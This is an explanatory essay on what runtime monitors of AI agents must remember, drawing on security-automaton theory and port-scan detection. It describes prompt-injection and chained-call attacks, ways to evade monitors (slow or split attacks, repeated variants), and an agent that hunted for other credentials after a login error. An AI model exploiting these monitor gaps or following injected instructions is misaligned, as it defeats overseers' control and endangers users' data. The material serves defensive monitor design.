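# What runtime monitors of AI agents should remember about a session

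## What a monitor sees and what it can keep

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example to open files, run code, search a database or send an email. A tool call is one request to run a tool with given arguments. A session is one continuous run of the agent on a task, from the first message to the end, and the transcript is the complete ordered record of that session's messages, tool calls and results. A runtime monitor is a program outside the agent that checks each action before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or escalates it, usually to a person.

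Some commercial agents now come with such a monitor switched on. Since August 14, 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has by default used an automatic check instead of the user's approval in new sessions for individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that Anthropic made the change because people had largely stopped reading the approval prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89% of them.

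Monitors guard against threats such as prompt injection, in which content the agent reads contains hidden instructions meant to redirect it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A user asks for a summary of a vendor's document, which contains an instruction to send internal data to a stranger's address. Companies have planted such text too. The Hacker News reports in *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) that Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 it would stop sending AI agents prompts meant to obtain local data and operating instructions, a practice it described as an anti-abuse measure.

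How often injections work depends heavily on the model. In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned, 19% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with no monitor running, and 5.8% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with Anthropic's monitor, though even without it only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Repeated attempts can still succeed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives a 2.0% success rate against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan.

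Agents also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a session in which the agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. The monitor can block a harmful action without determining why the agent attempted it.

The monitor sits between the agent and its tools and checks each action after the agent has chosen it but before it changes anything. *Kairos* (2026), which describes one such system, notes that a monitor outside the agent can observe only events that cross the agent's input and output layer. Designers may narrow the view further on purpose. The check in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results that tools return. Leaving out the prose prevents the agent from persuading the monitor, and leaving out the results keeps planted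 text away from it. Anthropic accepts that the monitor therefore lacks some useful information. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent found the ID in a query result or made it up. Remembering more of the session would not help, because the monitor never received the query result.

### Two sessions with the same calls

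Many attacks are not visible in any single tool call. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites success rates above 90% for STAC, a set of attacks that chain harmless-looking calls, and notes that most defenses shipped with agents check calls or prompts one at a time. In *OpenAgentFlow*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how three routine steps can leak salaries outside the company: one agent reads payroll data, a second works it into a budget report, and a third sends the report to a customer.

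Two invented sessions illustrate the difficulty. In session A, an agent reads a vendor's web page, reads a payroll file, and emails payroll data to an outside address. In session B, it makes the same calls in the same order, but the email contains only the vendor's public price list.

Session B is a benign twin of session A, a harmless session built to differ from an attack session only in what makes it harmless. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) is built entirely from a stricter kind of pair, in which the final action is identical and only the earlier steps differ, for instance because an approval is missing.

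Sessions A and B are the same up to the third call. They differ in the body of the email and in where its contents came from. If the body lists names and salaries, a monitor with no memory might recognize payroll data. If the agent has removed the names and left only a column of figures, the body looks much like a price list, and the monitor has to connect it with what the agent read earlier. Blocking both emails would stop the attack but raise the false positive rate, the share of harmless sessions or actions that the monitor flags.

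### One state, one answer

A monitor's session state is whatever it keeps about earlier events when it judges the next one. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines a monitor by a starting state, a rule that decides on a proposed call given the current state, and a rule that updates the state after each event. In the simplest example, the state is the set of tools the agent may use, which starts as {Fetch, Inbox}. When the agent reads an untrusted email, the update rule removes Fetch. Suppose the email contains an instruction to fetch an attacker's web address that includes the user's account number, and the agent tries to follow it. The monitor denies the call because Fetch is no longer in the set.

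The monitor's decision rule uses only the session state and the proposed action, so *if two histories leave the monitor in the same session state, it must treat the next action alike*. If that action is fine after one history and harmful after the other, the monitor will be wrong about one of them. Adding randomness lets the verdict vary from one occasion to the next, but the odds stay the same for both histories.

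Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, works out what a checker can still do in that position. Write C(x) for the set of actions that are valid in situation x, and suppose the checker remembers only a summary z. The actions it can safely accept are those valid in every situation that shares the summary:

B(z) = ⋂ C(x), taken over all x with summary z.

Suppose a team of agents has a budget of 20 command runs. A checker that remembers only whether any runs are left cannot distinguish ten left from one. A request for five runs is valid with ten left but not with one, so the checker can safely grant only requests for a single run. If it remembers the number left, it can judge every request correctly.

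The monitor's state must also contain enough information to compute the next state. A monitor might store only whether the agent has any runs left. This is enough to judge a request for a single run correctly, whether one or two runs remain. After that run, the stored value should change to "no" if one run remained and stay at "yes" if two did, but the monitor can't tell which case applies. Two histories can safely share a state only if the same continuations are valid after both. Automata theory derives the limits of small memories from this condition.

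A more capable judge does not solve this problem. Heng gave the model GPT-6 Sol a log of 60 changes to a shared setting and asked which version was current. The model solved all 40 tasks when the last event was visible, but only 12 to 17 when that event was hidden. Guessing would yield about 13. Longer reasoning, a second reviewer, and majority voting each made no significant difference, but adding one sentence that named the current version brought the score back to 40. The experiment tested agents choosing an action, but a language model acting as the monitor faces the same limit.

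The effect also appears in working software. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes a test of a rule that restricts edits based on untrusted sources. A checker that kept no state blocked all eight edits it should have, but it also blocked all four clean ones, because the agent's history had by then been reduced to summaries that looked the same whether or not their sources were trusted. The test was small, with twelve edits and scripted models, but the mechanism is the one the principle predicts.

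### From no memory to the whole transcript

Existing monitors range from remembering nothing to remembering everything. The table lists their memories roughly by size and shows what each would hold just before the email in session A or B.

| What the monitor keeps | Contents just before the email |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Empty |
| Flags and sets | "Has read untrusted content: yes"; sensitive sources read: {payroll file} |
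| Counters | Two reads, no refusals |
| Risk score | One number, perhaps higher since the payroll read |
| Window of recent events | The last few events, here including both reads |
| Event graph | Both calls and their results, with arrows for possible influence |
| Full transcript | The user's request, both calls, the text of the web page and of the payroll file |

The "myopic" monitor in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, keeps no history of the session. A small language model receives each action on its own and returns a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1. By default, the monitor blocks actions that score 0.5 or above.

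Flags, sets, counters and scores are all session summaries, meaning small states with a fixed form. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of them to track which sensitive items a session has exposed, which permissions it has accumulated, how often the agent has attempted something unsafe and how much it has spent. A risk score compresses the session further, into a single number for how suspicious it has become, updated at each step, so many different histories produce the same score.

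An event graph stores events as nodes and possible influence between them as edges. It is a kind of provenance record, meaning a record of which earlier events or data influenced a later event or value. A monitor can use the graph to propagate taint, a label such as "untrusted" or "secret" that passes from data to whatever depends on it. Palumbo and colleagues enforce rules over such a graph.

A monitor that stores more cannot always detect more. If the agent makes fifty harmless calls after opening the payroll file, a window of the last twenty events no longer contains the read, but a single flag still records it. A flag for "has read payroll" has the same value in sessions A and B, so it cannot tell them apart. A set of the sensitive values can, at least when the agent copies the data without disguising it. Chen and colleagues' monitor stores such values. For example, it records a phone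 number returned by a contacts lookup and can later match it in the body of an email. An event graph separates the two sessions only if its edges show what went into the email, since the agent had already read the payroll file in both.

Memories also differ in how legible they are, meaning how easily a person can read the session state and see why the monitor blocked an action. An entry such as "Fetch is no longer in the set, because the agent read an untrusted email" is legible because it gives the reason. A risk score of 0.71 is legible only if the monitor also stores which events raised it. A transcript is readable, but it may be very long, and it doesn't record why the model that judged it reached its verdict. Hossain and colleagues designed their monitor to be legible, so a person can trace each decision to a named rule, a finding about a call's arguments, or a threshold that the score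 crossed.

### Six classes of attack

The categories below group attacks by what a monitor has to remember to tell them from harmless work. They are working categories, not an established taxonomy.

*Repetition* means many refused attempts. An agent that finds a safer route after one refusal is behaving well, but an agent that keeps submitting variants of a forbidden deletion, hoping one will pass, is not. A monitor can tell them apart by counting refusals. In Claude Code, the monitor stops the agent and calls in the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic allows more than one refusal because the monitor wrongly blocks about one harmless call in 250, so stopping at the first would end most long sessions. However, a count doesn't record what the agent was trying to do. *ClawSentry* (2026) describes a monitor that stores compact records of the effects it has denied,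 so that it can recognize a second attempt at the same effect through a different tool.

A *combination* is a pair of actions that must not both happen in one session. For example, an agent can safely read a payroll file and save a summary to an internal folder, but it must not read the file and also upload it to an outside server. A monitor needs only two flags to enforce a rule against doing both, but the rule would also block session B because the flags don't record what the agent sent.

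In attacks on *order*, the same events are harmless in one sequence and harmful in another. Suppose an agent edits a contract, a manager approves it, and the agent sends it. In a second session, the manager approves the contract before the agent edits and sends it. Two flags, "edited" and "approved", end up with the same values in both sessions. If every edit clears the "approved" flag, that flag alone distinguishes the sessions, so the monitor needs no more memory. Dongol proves a related result that removing an agent's ability to send messages before the first untrusted read prevents injected sends, while removing it after the agent has read both an untrusted email and a secret leaves a gap in which the injected message can go out.

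*Flow* concerns which data reached which call, and sessions A and B are its harmful and harmless pair.

*Binding* is about whether an approval covered the specific item being sent. If a user approves a reply to a customer and the agent sends it, no harm is done. But the agent might instead follow an instruction in the customer's email and send private data. Dongol shows that a monitor which remembers only "one send approved" lets the private data through. Sending it also uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted. Storing the exact approved text closes this leak, except to an attacker who can see when messages are sent. If the private data happens to equal the approved reply, the reply goes out a step early, and the attacker learns that the two match.

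Knowing who gave an approval is not enough either. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) notes that checking a permission's origin does not catch permissions that have the right author but the wrong scope, or that are no longer valid. Binding an approval to an action is also hard for monitors that retain a lot. On 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, Anthropic's monitor missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the monitor recognized the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said amounted to consent. One user had asked the agent to clean up a code change, which did not give it permission to overwrite the shared history.

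The last class is *spread across sessions*. In a harmless case, an agent saves a note on Monday that a vendor prefers invoices as PDFs, and on Thursday it sends one. In a harmful case, text on the vendor's page leads the agent to save a note that all invoices should also go to a second address, and on Thursday it sends one there. A monitor that clears its state after each session has no record on Thursday of where the note came from. *Bad Memory* (2026) studies injections that persist in an agent's memory and finds that their success varies substantially between systems and models. An attacker can also divide the work among several accounts, so that no single transcript contains the attack. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) addresses this with monitors that examine groups of users together, though their advantage narrows as the volume of harmless traffic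 grows very large.

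## Which rules a small memory can enforce

Computer scientists first worked out what a monitor can do with limited memory by studying ordinary programs. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) models the monitor as a *security automaton*, a state machine that runs alongside the program. Before each step, the automaton looks up its current state and the proposed event in a transition table. If the table has an entry for that pair, the program takes the step and the automaton moves to the state listed there. Otherwise, the monitor halts the program.

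Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", in which every event is legal. Reading a file moves it to the state "file read", in which everything except sending is legal. The monitor stores a single bit, however long the program runs.

Such a monitor observes only the steps so far, so it can enforce a rule only if every violation shows up after finitely many steps and no later step can repair it. Computer scientists call these rules *safety properties*. The ban on sending after reading is a safety property because the forbidden send is itself the violation. "Every customer who pays receives the service" is not, because the service may still arrive. A monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else after taking payment, but it can't make the seller deliver.

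*On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (Roşu, 2012) proves that safety properties are exactly the rules that require some condition on the past to hold at every step. One example is "take a command from a user only if the user has logged in and has not logged out since". Checking such a condition can be arbitrarily hard, because the rule can encode any yes-or-no question about the natural numbers.

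A few safety properties are impossible for a monitor to enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. The monitor can detect that the limit is approaching, but it can't stop time from passing. It can enforce a limit measured in program steps, because it can prevent further steps.

The model also assumes that the program cannot tamper with the monitor's state and that the monitor recognizes every relevant event. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. An agent with a command line can send data by email, by file upload, or inside a web address that it fetches. A monitor that recognizes only the email tool will miss the other two, however large its memory is.

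### Why information flow needs a stricter rule

Suppose an agent reads a payroll file and then emails the single word "no" to an outsider. The email leaks information if the agent would have written "yes" had a certain name been in the file, but not if it would have written "no" whatever the file contained. The two cases can produce identical transcripts, so even a monitor with the full transcript can't tell them apart. Doing so would require information about what the agent would have done with a different file.

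Schneider's argument for this limit concerns sets of runs. In a program with a secret bit and a public bit, where all four combinations can occur, the public bit reveals nothing about the secret one. If a monitor blocks the two runs in which the bits differ, it creates a leak, because the public bit now equals the secret bit in every remaining run. Those runs themselves have not changed, so whether a run leaks depends on which other runs are possible.

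Monitors avoid this problem by enforcing a stricter rule that they can check within a single run, such as no sending after reading. If the stricter rule holds, nothing leaks through messages, but the monitor also blocks harmless work. In the previous section's example, it would block the vendor's price list along with the payroll data. Taint gives a closer approximation because the monitor blocks a send only when labeled data may have reached the message.

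### A monitor that keeps only a set

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studies what a monitor loses if it forgets the order of events. Fong's monitor stores the set H of events that it has permitted so far. When it permits another event a, the new state is

H ∪ {a}.

The state is a set of past events, so it doesn't record their order or how many times each occurred. The designer chooses only which events are legal for each set. Agent monitors such as NEXUS combine such sets with counters.

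Fong shows that remembering only the set of past events is not always enough, using a policy over four events that permits only the sequences abcd and badc, along with their beginnings. The monitor holds {a, b} after both ab and ba. In that state it must permit c, because the policy permits c after ab, and d, because the policy permits d after ba. It therefore accepts abd, which the policy forbids, and by the same reasoning it accepts the full sequences abdc and bacd. If it refused c or d in that state, it would block a legal sequence.

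Many practical rules don't depend on the order of events, so a monitor can enforce them by remembering only the set of past events. The Chinese Wall policy, designed for consultants, prevents anyone from seeing the files of two competitors. Someone who has opened one bank's files may open more of them, or an oil company's, but not a rival bank's. The monitor needs to know which files the person has opened, but not the order.

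The low-water-mark policy protects trusted data from untrusted sources. Each file has an integrity level, and a program's level falls to that of the least trustworthy file it has read. The program may write only to files at or below its level. An agent that has read a public web page could still write to a scratch file but not to a live system's settings. The set of files read determines the program's level, so Fong's monitor can enforce the rule. For a single agent and three ranked levels, the monitor would need to remember only the agent's current level, which fits in two bits.

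One-out-of-k authorization sorts programs by what they do. In Fong's example, a browser may connect to the network, an editor may open the user's files, and a shell may start other programs. All three may also interact with the user. Once a program has opened a network connection, it counts as a browser and can't open the user's files. The monitor permits a new action only if at least one of the k permitted profiles includes both that action and every action the program has already taken.

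Fong then arranges all possible memories in a lattice, an ordering in which some pairs have no ranking. One memory ranks above another if it distinguishes every pair of histories that the other does, and at least one more. The full history is at the top, and a monitor with no memory, which always gives the same answer to a given action, is at the bottom. Fong proves that a memory can enforce every rule that a lower-ranked one can, and at least one more.

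The set of past events lies in between, as does stack inspection, a method used in Java in which the monitor considers only the functions that are currently running. Each can enforce a rule that the other can't. Stack inspection lets a monitor forbid b while a is running but permit it afterward, and the set of past events lets it forbid b forever once a has run.

Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, object to stack inspection because it ignores functions that have finished. Untrusted code may run, change a file name, and return, after which trusted code deletes the wrong file. They propose storing only the program's current rights. Whenever a piece of code runs, the monitor removes every right that this code lacks:

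new rights = old rights ∩ rights of the code that runs.

A monitor that tracks a small, fixed list of rights needs one bit of state per right. Dongol's monitor, which removes the Fetch tool after an agent reads untrusted email, works the same way. Abadi and Fournet also let trusted code deliberately restore some rights, so the order of events matters.

*Execution Monitoring Enforcement Under Memory-Limitation Constraints* (Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi, 2008) introduced bounded history automata to classify the rules that monitors can enforce when their memory is limited in length. The previous section's comparison of a window of recent events with a single flag showed that what such a monitor keeps matters as much as how much it keeps.

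### One bit that captures order

In the previous section's contract example, an agent may send a contract only if a manager has approved it since the last edit. Fong's set can't enforce this rule because it contains "edit" and "approve" regardless of which came first. The single "approved" flag is enough to enforce the rule, because every edit clears it.

Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, have an operator for conditions like this. They write [approve, edit) for "an approval has occurred, and no edit has occurred since". The monitor computes its value from the current event and the previous value:

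bit now = no edit now, and (approval now, or bit before).

| Event | Bit if the edit comes first | Bit if the approval comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| First change | Edit: 0 | Approval: 1 |
| Second change | Approval: 1 | Edit: 0 |
| Send | Legal | Blocked |

The bit can't always replace the set, because it doesn't record which bank's files a consultant has opened. In Fong's lattice, neither memory ranks above the other.

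Fong also shows that a set-based monitor can enforce more rules if it can delete entries. For example, it can enforce the contract rule by removing "approve" from the set at each edit. But with two kinds of event, there are only four possible sets and eight possible histories of three events, so the monitor cannot enforce a rule that treats all eight differently, whatever it deletes.

These comparisons also depend on what counts as an event. Fong points out that if every event includes its position in the sequence, a monitor that keeps only the set of events can enforce any rule that a monitor with the full history can. An agent monitor that stores numbered tool calls in a set in effect keeps the whole list of calls.

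### Counting the states a rule needs

Under the previous section's condition for sharing a state, two histories belong to the same class if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result in automata theory, shows that the smallest correct monitor for a rule has one state per class.

The theorem divides the legal histories under Fong's policy of abcd and badc into eight classes. Seven contain one history each: the empty history, a, b, ab, ba, abc and bad. The two complete sequences share the eighth, since nothing may follow either of them. A monitor can record the current class in three bits. Fong's set needs four bits, one for each kind of event, and still cannot enforce the policy.

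Roşu's example of a one-time access key shows that a rule that allows more sessions can need fewer states. A client activates the key, uses it at most once, and then closes it. The monitor needs four states: not activated, activated, used, and closed. If the client may use the key any number of times, infinitely many sessions are legal, but the monitor needs only three states because it no longer has to distinguish "activated" from "used".

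The table applies the same count to several rules, including the limit on refusals in Claude Code from the previous section. It leaves out histories that already break the rule, since the monitor has halted those runs.

| Rule | Classes of legal history | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| No sending after a file read | 2 | 1 |
| Send only if approved since the last edit | 2 | 1 |
| One-time key, used at most once | 4 | 2 |
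| Only abcd or badc | 8 | 3 |
| Stop at 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total | 54 | 6 |

For a rule fixed in advance over a finite list of items, a monitor that stores only a few bits can make exactly the same decisions as one that stores the full transcript. Schneider expected most real rules to be like this, noting that the security policies in use at the time needed only modest storage.

### From a written rule to stored bits

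Designers can use an algorithm to find these states. Havelund and Roşu wrote one that turns a rule in past-time temporal logic into a monitor. This logic adds operators such as "previously", "at some time in the past" and "since" to "and", "or" and "not". The value of each operator depends only on the current event and on values from one step earlier, so the monitor never has to reread the history.

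The algorithm splits a rule into its subformulas, the statements that make it up, and stores two bits for each, one for its current value and one for its previous value. The contract rule has five subformulas (send, approve, edit, the interval, and the whole implication), so it takes ten bits, although only the interval's bit has to be kept from one step to the next. The running time grows in proportion to the number of events, and the memory stays constant.

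*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, a system that checks rules in this logic against conversations with a language model. The survey also notes that the plain version of the logic has no arithmetic. To limit a rate over a rolling window, a designer needs a special encoding or a richer language.

In *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, Galletta (2026) applies similar ideas in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The monitor, BPFence, uses eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. One of its rules targets an intruder who reads a login key for SSH, a protocol for controlling other machines, then opens an SSH connection, and finally runs a command. Many services legitimately take each of these steps.

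BPFence keeps two flags for each process. "Key read" turns on when the process reads an SSH key. "Connected" turns on when the process opens an SSH connection, but only if "key read" is already on. If the process tries to run a program once "connected" is on, the monitor kills it. Because "connected" can turn on only after "key read", two bits are enough to track the order of all three steps.

Each additional flag adds about 19 nanoseconds to a check. With a policy that included the SSH rule, a busy web server handled 5.5% fewer requests per second. In seven case studies, BPFence blocked or reported every attack and left the harmless programs alone. Each case study had only one harmless program, so this is weak evidence about false positives. Galletta also assumes that attackers don't actively try to evade the rules.

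Galletta did add some protection against evasion. A process can start a child process and let it finish the attack, so BPFence copies the parent's flags to the child. An agent that hands part of its task to a second agent poses the same problem.

In BPFence's core language, flags turn on but never off while the process runs, so they can express that an event has happened but not that it has happened since another event. A designer could forbid sending the contract once it has been edited after an approval. But a new approval would not lift the ban, so the monitor would block a legitimate send.

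### When memory has to grow

The rules so far mention a fixed list of events. Agents also handle files, recipients and database records that nobody can list beforehand. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses a logic that can express rules about any number of such items, for example:

for every object o, an irreversible action on o requires an earlier approval of o.

If a rule lets an agent delete only the files a user has approved, the monitor must remember which files those are. When two histories have different sets of approved files, some file is in one set but not the other, and deleting it is legal after only one of the histories. The monitor must therefore distinguish every possible set of approvals. With n files there are 2ⁿ sets, so it needs n bits, and its memory must grow without limit if the number of files does. *Efficient runtime verification of first-order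 temporal properties* notes that a fixed amount of memory is enough for rules that don't involve data such as file names.

A monitor's memory use may grow slowly in practice. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) explains that a monitor has to remember each item until the rule's conditions on it hold, so memory use depends on how long that takes. In tests on random traces of 100 events, the paper's automaton-based monitor stayed roughly the same size. If each approval covers only one deletion, an agent monitor can discard approvals once they are used.

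A designer could also store a single flag for "something has been approved", but then an approval to delete one file would cover every other file. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tests five simple rules that don't match approvals to objects. They flagged 71.8% of the attack chains in the STAC collection and 70.1% of successful attacks on GPT-4o in another benchmark, AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky type of action, as a list of keywords could have done. Storing the approved objects would not have prevented these false alarms.

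When memory is limited, what a monitor discards determines which mistakes it can make. If it discards an old approval for a deletion, it will block the deletion until the user approves it again. If it discards the record that an agent has read a secret, it may let the secret out. Schneider's analysis supports risking the unnecessary block, since forbidding extra runs never breaks a safety property. BPFence instead risks missing violations of one type of rule, which requires a response before a deadline, such as closing each file within five seconds. It stores open deadlines in a fixed-size table and discards the least recently used entry when the table is full, so a missed deadline can go unnoticed.

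A monitor also needs more memory when nobody knows in advance which rules it will have to enforce. Fong's ordering implies that if a summary merges two histories, a monitor that stores only that summary can't enforce a rule that forbids some action after just one of them. For example, suppose a monitor stores only whether each agent has read untrusted content, and halfway through a session the security team learns that attackers have taken over a particular website. The team wants to restrict agents that visited the site, but the monitor hasn't recorded which sites each agent read.

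A monitor that keeps the full record of events can apply the new rule to everything it has recorded. *VIGIL* (2026) describes an agent monitor that checks its rules against the recorded events of the run. It translates each decision into a single query for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. A language model that judges whether an action "looks suspicious" needs the full record even more. It follows no written rule, so nobody can work out beforehand which histories it could safely treat as the same.

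## Counting failed connections: port-scan detection

The rules in the previous section divide histories into legal and illegal ones, but often a monitor has only statistical evidence, because attackers and ordinary users do the same things at different rates. In port scanning, for example, an attacker tries to connect to many addresses on a network, looking for machines that run a service with a known weakness. Zeek (2026), the project that maintains the network monitor of the same name, compares the attacker to a burglar who tries fifty doorknobs on one street, whereas trying one is innocent.

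Early detectors flagged any source that contacted N destinations within T seconds. Snort, an open-source monitor, used a default of five addresses within 60 seconds. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) point out two weaknesses of this rule. An attacker who knows the time window can evade it by scanning more slowly. At four addresses a minute, a scanner could try all 512 addresses of a small network in just over two hours without triggering an alert. The rule can also flag harmless programs that contact many machines, such as search-engine crawlers.

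Failed connections are better evidence because a scanner doesn't know which addresses are in use. Bro, the monitor that later became Zeek, counted only failures for several common services. At the two laboratories that supplied Jung and colleagues' data, it flagged a source once it had counted attempts to 20 different addresses.

### Weighing each attempt

In the laboratories' logs, the share of failures separated scanners from other sources, but the number of failures did not, because some scanners try thousands of addresses and others only a few. Apart from the known attackers, most sources had failed either at none of the addresses they tried or at all of them.

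Jung and colleagues therefore built a detector that compares two hypotheses about each source, that it is a scanner and that it is an ordinary user. After each attempt, the detector updates the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the first hypothesis explains the outcomes so far:

Λ = ∏ P(outcome i | scanner) / P(outcome i | ordinary user).

The ratio starts at 1. The paper assumes that connection attempts succeed 80% of the time for ordinary users and 20% of the time for scanners. A scanner's attempt is then four times as likely to fail as an ordinary user's (0.8/0.2), so each failure multiplies the ratio by 4 and each success divides it by 4.

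The detector stops when the ratio reaches one of two thresholds. The operator chooses α, the highest acceptable chance of flagging an ordinary user, and β, the lowest acceptable chance of catching a scanner. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.99, the thresholds are

- upper: β/α = 99, at which the detector raises the alarm;
- lower: (1 − β)/(1 − α) = 1/99, at which it classifies the source as ordinary.

Four straight failures take the ratio past 99. If one success comes among the failures, the alarm takes two more attempts.

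| Outcomes | Ratio after each attempt |
|---|---|
| Four failures | 4, 16, 64, 256 (alarm) |
| Two failures, a success, three failures | 4, 16, 4, 16, 64, 256 (alarm) |

The statistician Abraham Wald, who devised this kind of test in the 1940s, showed why the upper threshold limits false alarms. A scanner is at least 99 times as likely as an ordinary user to produce any given sequence that ends in an alarm. Adding up all such sequences, the chance of flagging a scanner is at least 99 times the chance of flagging an ordinary user. Since the chance of flagging a scanner cannot exceed 1, the chance of flagging an ordinary user cannot exceed 1/99. In this example it is only 1 in 257, because the ratio jumps from 64 to 256 rather than landing exactly on 99.

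Wald's test also needs the fewest observations on average of any sequential test whose error rates are no higher, whichever hypothesis is true. This is the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem, which *AgentAssay* (2026) cites when it applies the test to repeated trials of AI agents.

### Results at two laboratories

Jung and colleagues tested the detector on a day of recorded traffic from each of two sites. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had about 6,000 machines and received 15.6 million connections from 190,928 sources. The International Computer Science Institute had about 200 machines and received 161,122 connections. The table gives the results for Lawrence Berkeley. It counts only sources that tried at least four addresses, because the new test cannot give a result from fewer.

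| | Sequential test | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners on Bro's own list, flagged (of 121) | 121 | 121 | 63 |
| Other suspected scanners, flagged (of 692) | 659 | 0 | 28 |
| Harmless sources, flagged (of 2,811) | 30 | 0 | 57 |
| Average addresses tried before detection | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

At the smaller site, the sequential test flagged 241 of 243 scanners and suspects, with no false alarms. Bro and Snort flagged seven each.

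The labels favor the new test. Jung and colleagues counted a source as a suspect if its connections to more than 80% of the addresses it tried had failed, which is close to what the test measures, and they concede that their argument is nearly circular. Bro has a zero in the second row because suspects are, by definition, sources it had not flagged. A fairer check uses computer worms, programs that spread by themselves, which Bro had recognized by their code. The test flagged 27 of 32 at Berkeley and 45 of 51 at the other site. The rest had tried too few addresses for the test to reach a decision.

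The 30 false alarms amount to 1.1% of the harmless sources, close to the 1% target. All but one were web crawlers or proxies, which pass on traffic for many users. A crawler does scan the network, so the ratio classifies its behavior correctly, though the site's operators may not want to block it.

### When one number is enough

*New Sequential Methods for Detecting Portscanners* (2012) rewrites the ratio so that it depends only on the number of attempts and the share that succeeded. With the 80% and 20% settings, the formula is simpler still:

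Λ = 4^(failures − successes).

The ratio doesn't depend on the order of outcomes, so two failures followed by a success give the same ratio as a success followed by two failures. The model also assumes that outcomes are independent once we know what kind of source it is, so the next attempt has the same odds after either history. The ratio therefore contains all the past information relevant to the decision, and a detector with the full log couldn't do better. While the detector is undecided, the number of failures minus the number of successes ranges from −3 to 3. These seven values and the two final verdicts make nine states, which fit in four bits.

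If outcomes depend on one another, the ratio can leave out evidence. For example, if a scanner strictly alternates between dead and working addresses, the ratio moves between 4 and 1 and never reaches a threshold. Such a regular pattern might itself be suspicious, but the detector doesn't store it. To use it, the detector would need more memory and a model of whole sequences.

Dependence can also cause false alarms. At Berkeley, the test initially flagged three additional harmless sources. Machines at the laboratory had opened mail or login connections to them, and they had responded with a routine request to identify the user, which the laboratory's machines refused. These refusals had a common cause, so four were hardly stronger evidence than one, but the detector treated them as independent. Jung and colleagues removed these alarms by having the detector also remember which outside machines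 the laboratory had contacted first.

Refusals in an agent's session raise the same problem. The monitor in Claude Code wrongly blocks one harmless call in 250. If these errors were independent, the chance of it wrongly blocking three given harmless calls in a row would be about one in 16 million. But if an agent repeats a wrongly blocked command, the monitor will probably make the same error again, so three refusals may reflect one mistake.

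Attackers can exploit the ratio. Jung and colleagues note that a scanner could mix its probes with connections to servers it already knows. In the version they tested, the detector classifies a source as ordinary after four initial successes and ignores it from then on. Mell and Harang (2013), in *Limitations to Threshold Random Walk Scan Detection and Mitigating Enhancements*, propose three improvements that require extra computation and memory. Attackers can still evade the improved detector by dividing a scan among several sources, though this takes much more effort. Ordinary networks have also become harder to model. Alsaleh and van Oorschot, in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, observe that machines and services now often come and go, so a user whose usual servers have disappeared will produce failed connections, as a scanner does.

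### The memory behind the number

The detector counts only a source's first attempt at each address. Otherwise, someone who kept retrying one broken server would look like a scanner. To recognize first attempts, the detector has to store the addresses each source has already tried, along with the source's ratio and verdict. An attacker who forges source addresses can force it to create a new record for almost every packet. If the operator caps the memory, the attacker can fill it and then scan unnoticed.

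*Bro* (Paxson, 1999) describes two tables for detecting scans. One holds every pair of source and destination, and the other counts the destinations for each source. Neither table involves time, so Bro could catch a scan however slowly it ran, but the tables could grow very large. Paxson considered deleting old entries but noted that Bro would then miss slow scans. In the meantime, the operators restarted Bro periodically to free memory. Each restart erased all state, including anything Bro had recorded about a suspicious source it was monitoring closely.

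*Operational Experiences with High-Volume Network Intrusion Detection* (Dreger, Feldmann and colleagues, 2004) measured how much memory this policy used on a Munich research network with about 50,000 machines and up to 4,000 new connections per second. Bro's record of a connection took at least 240 bytes and averaged about 1 KB, or 6 to 8 KB if Bro also decoded web traffic. On a six-day recording, Bro used up its 1 GB of memory and crashed after two and a half days. It deleted the record of a connection only after seeing the connection close properly, and many never did.

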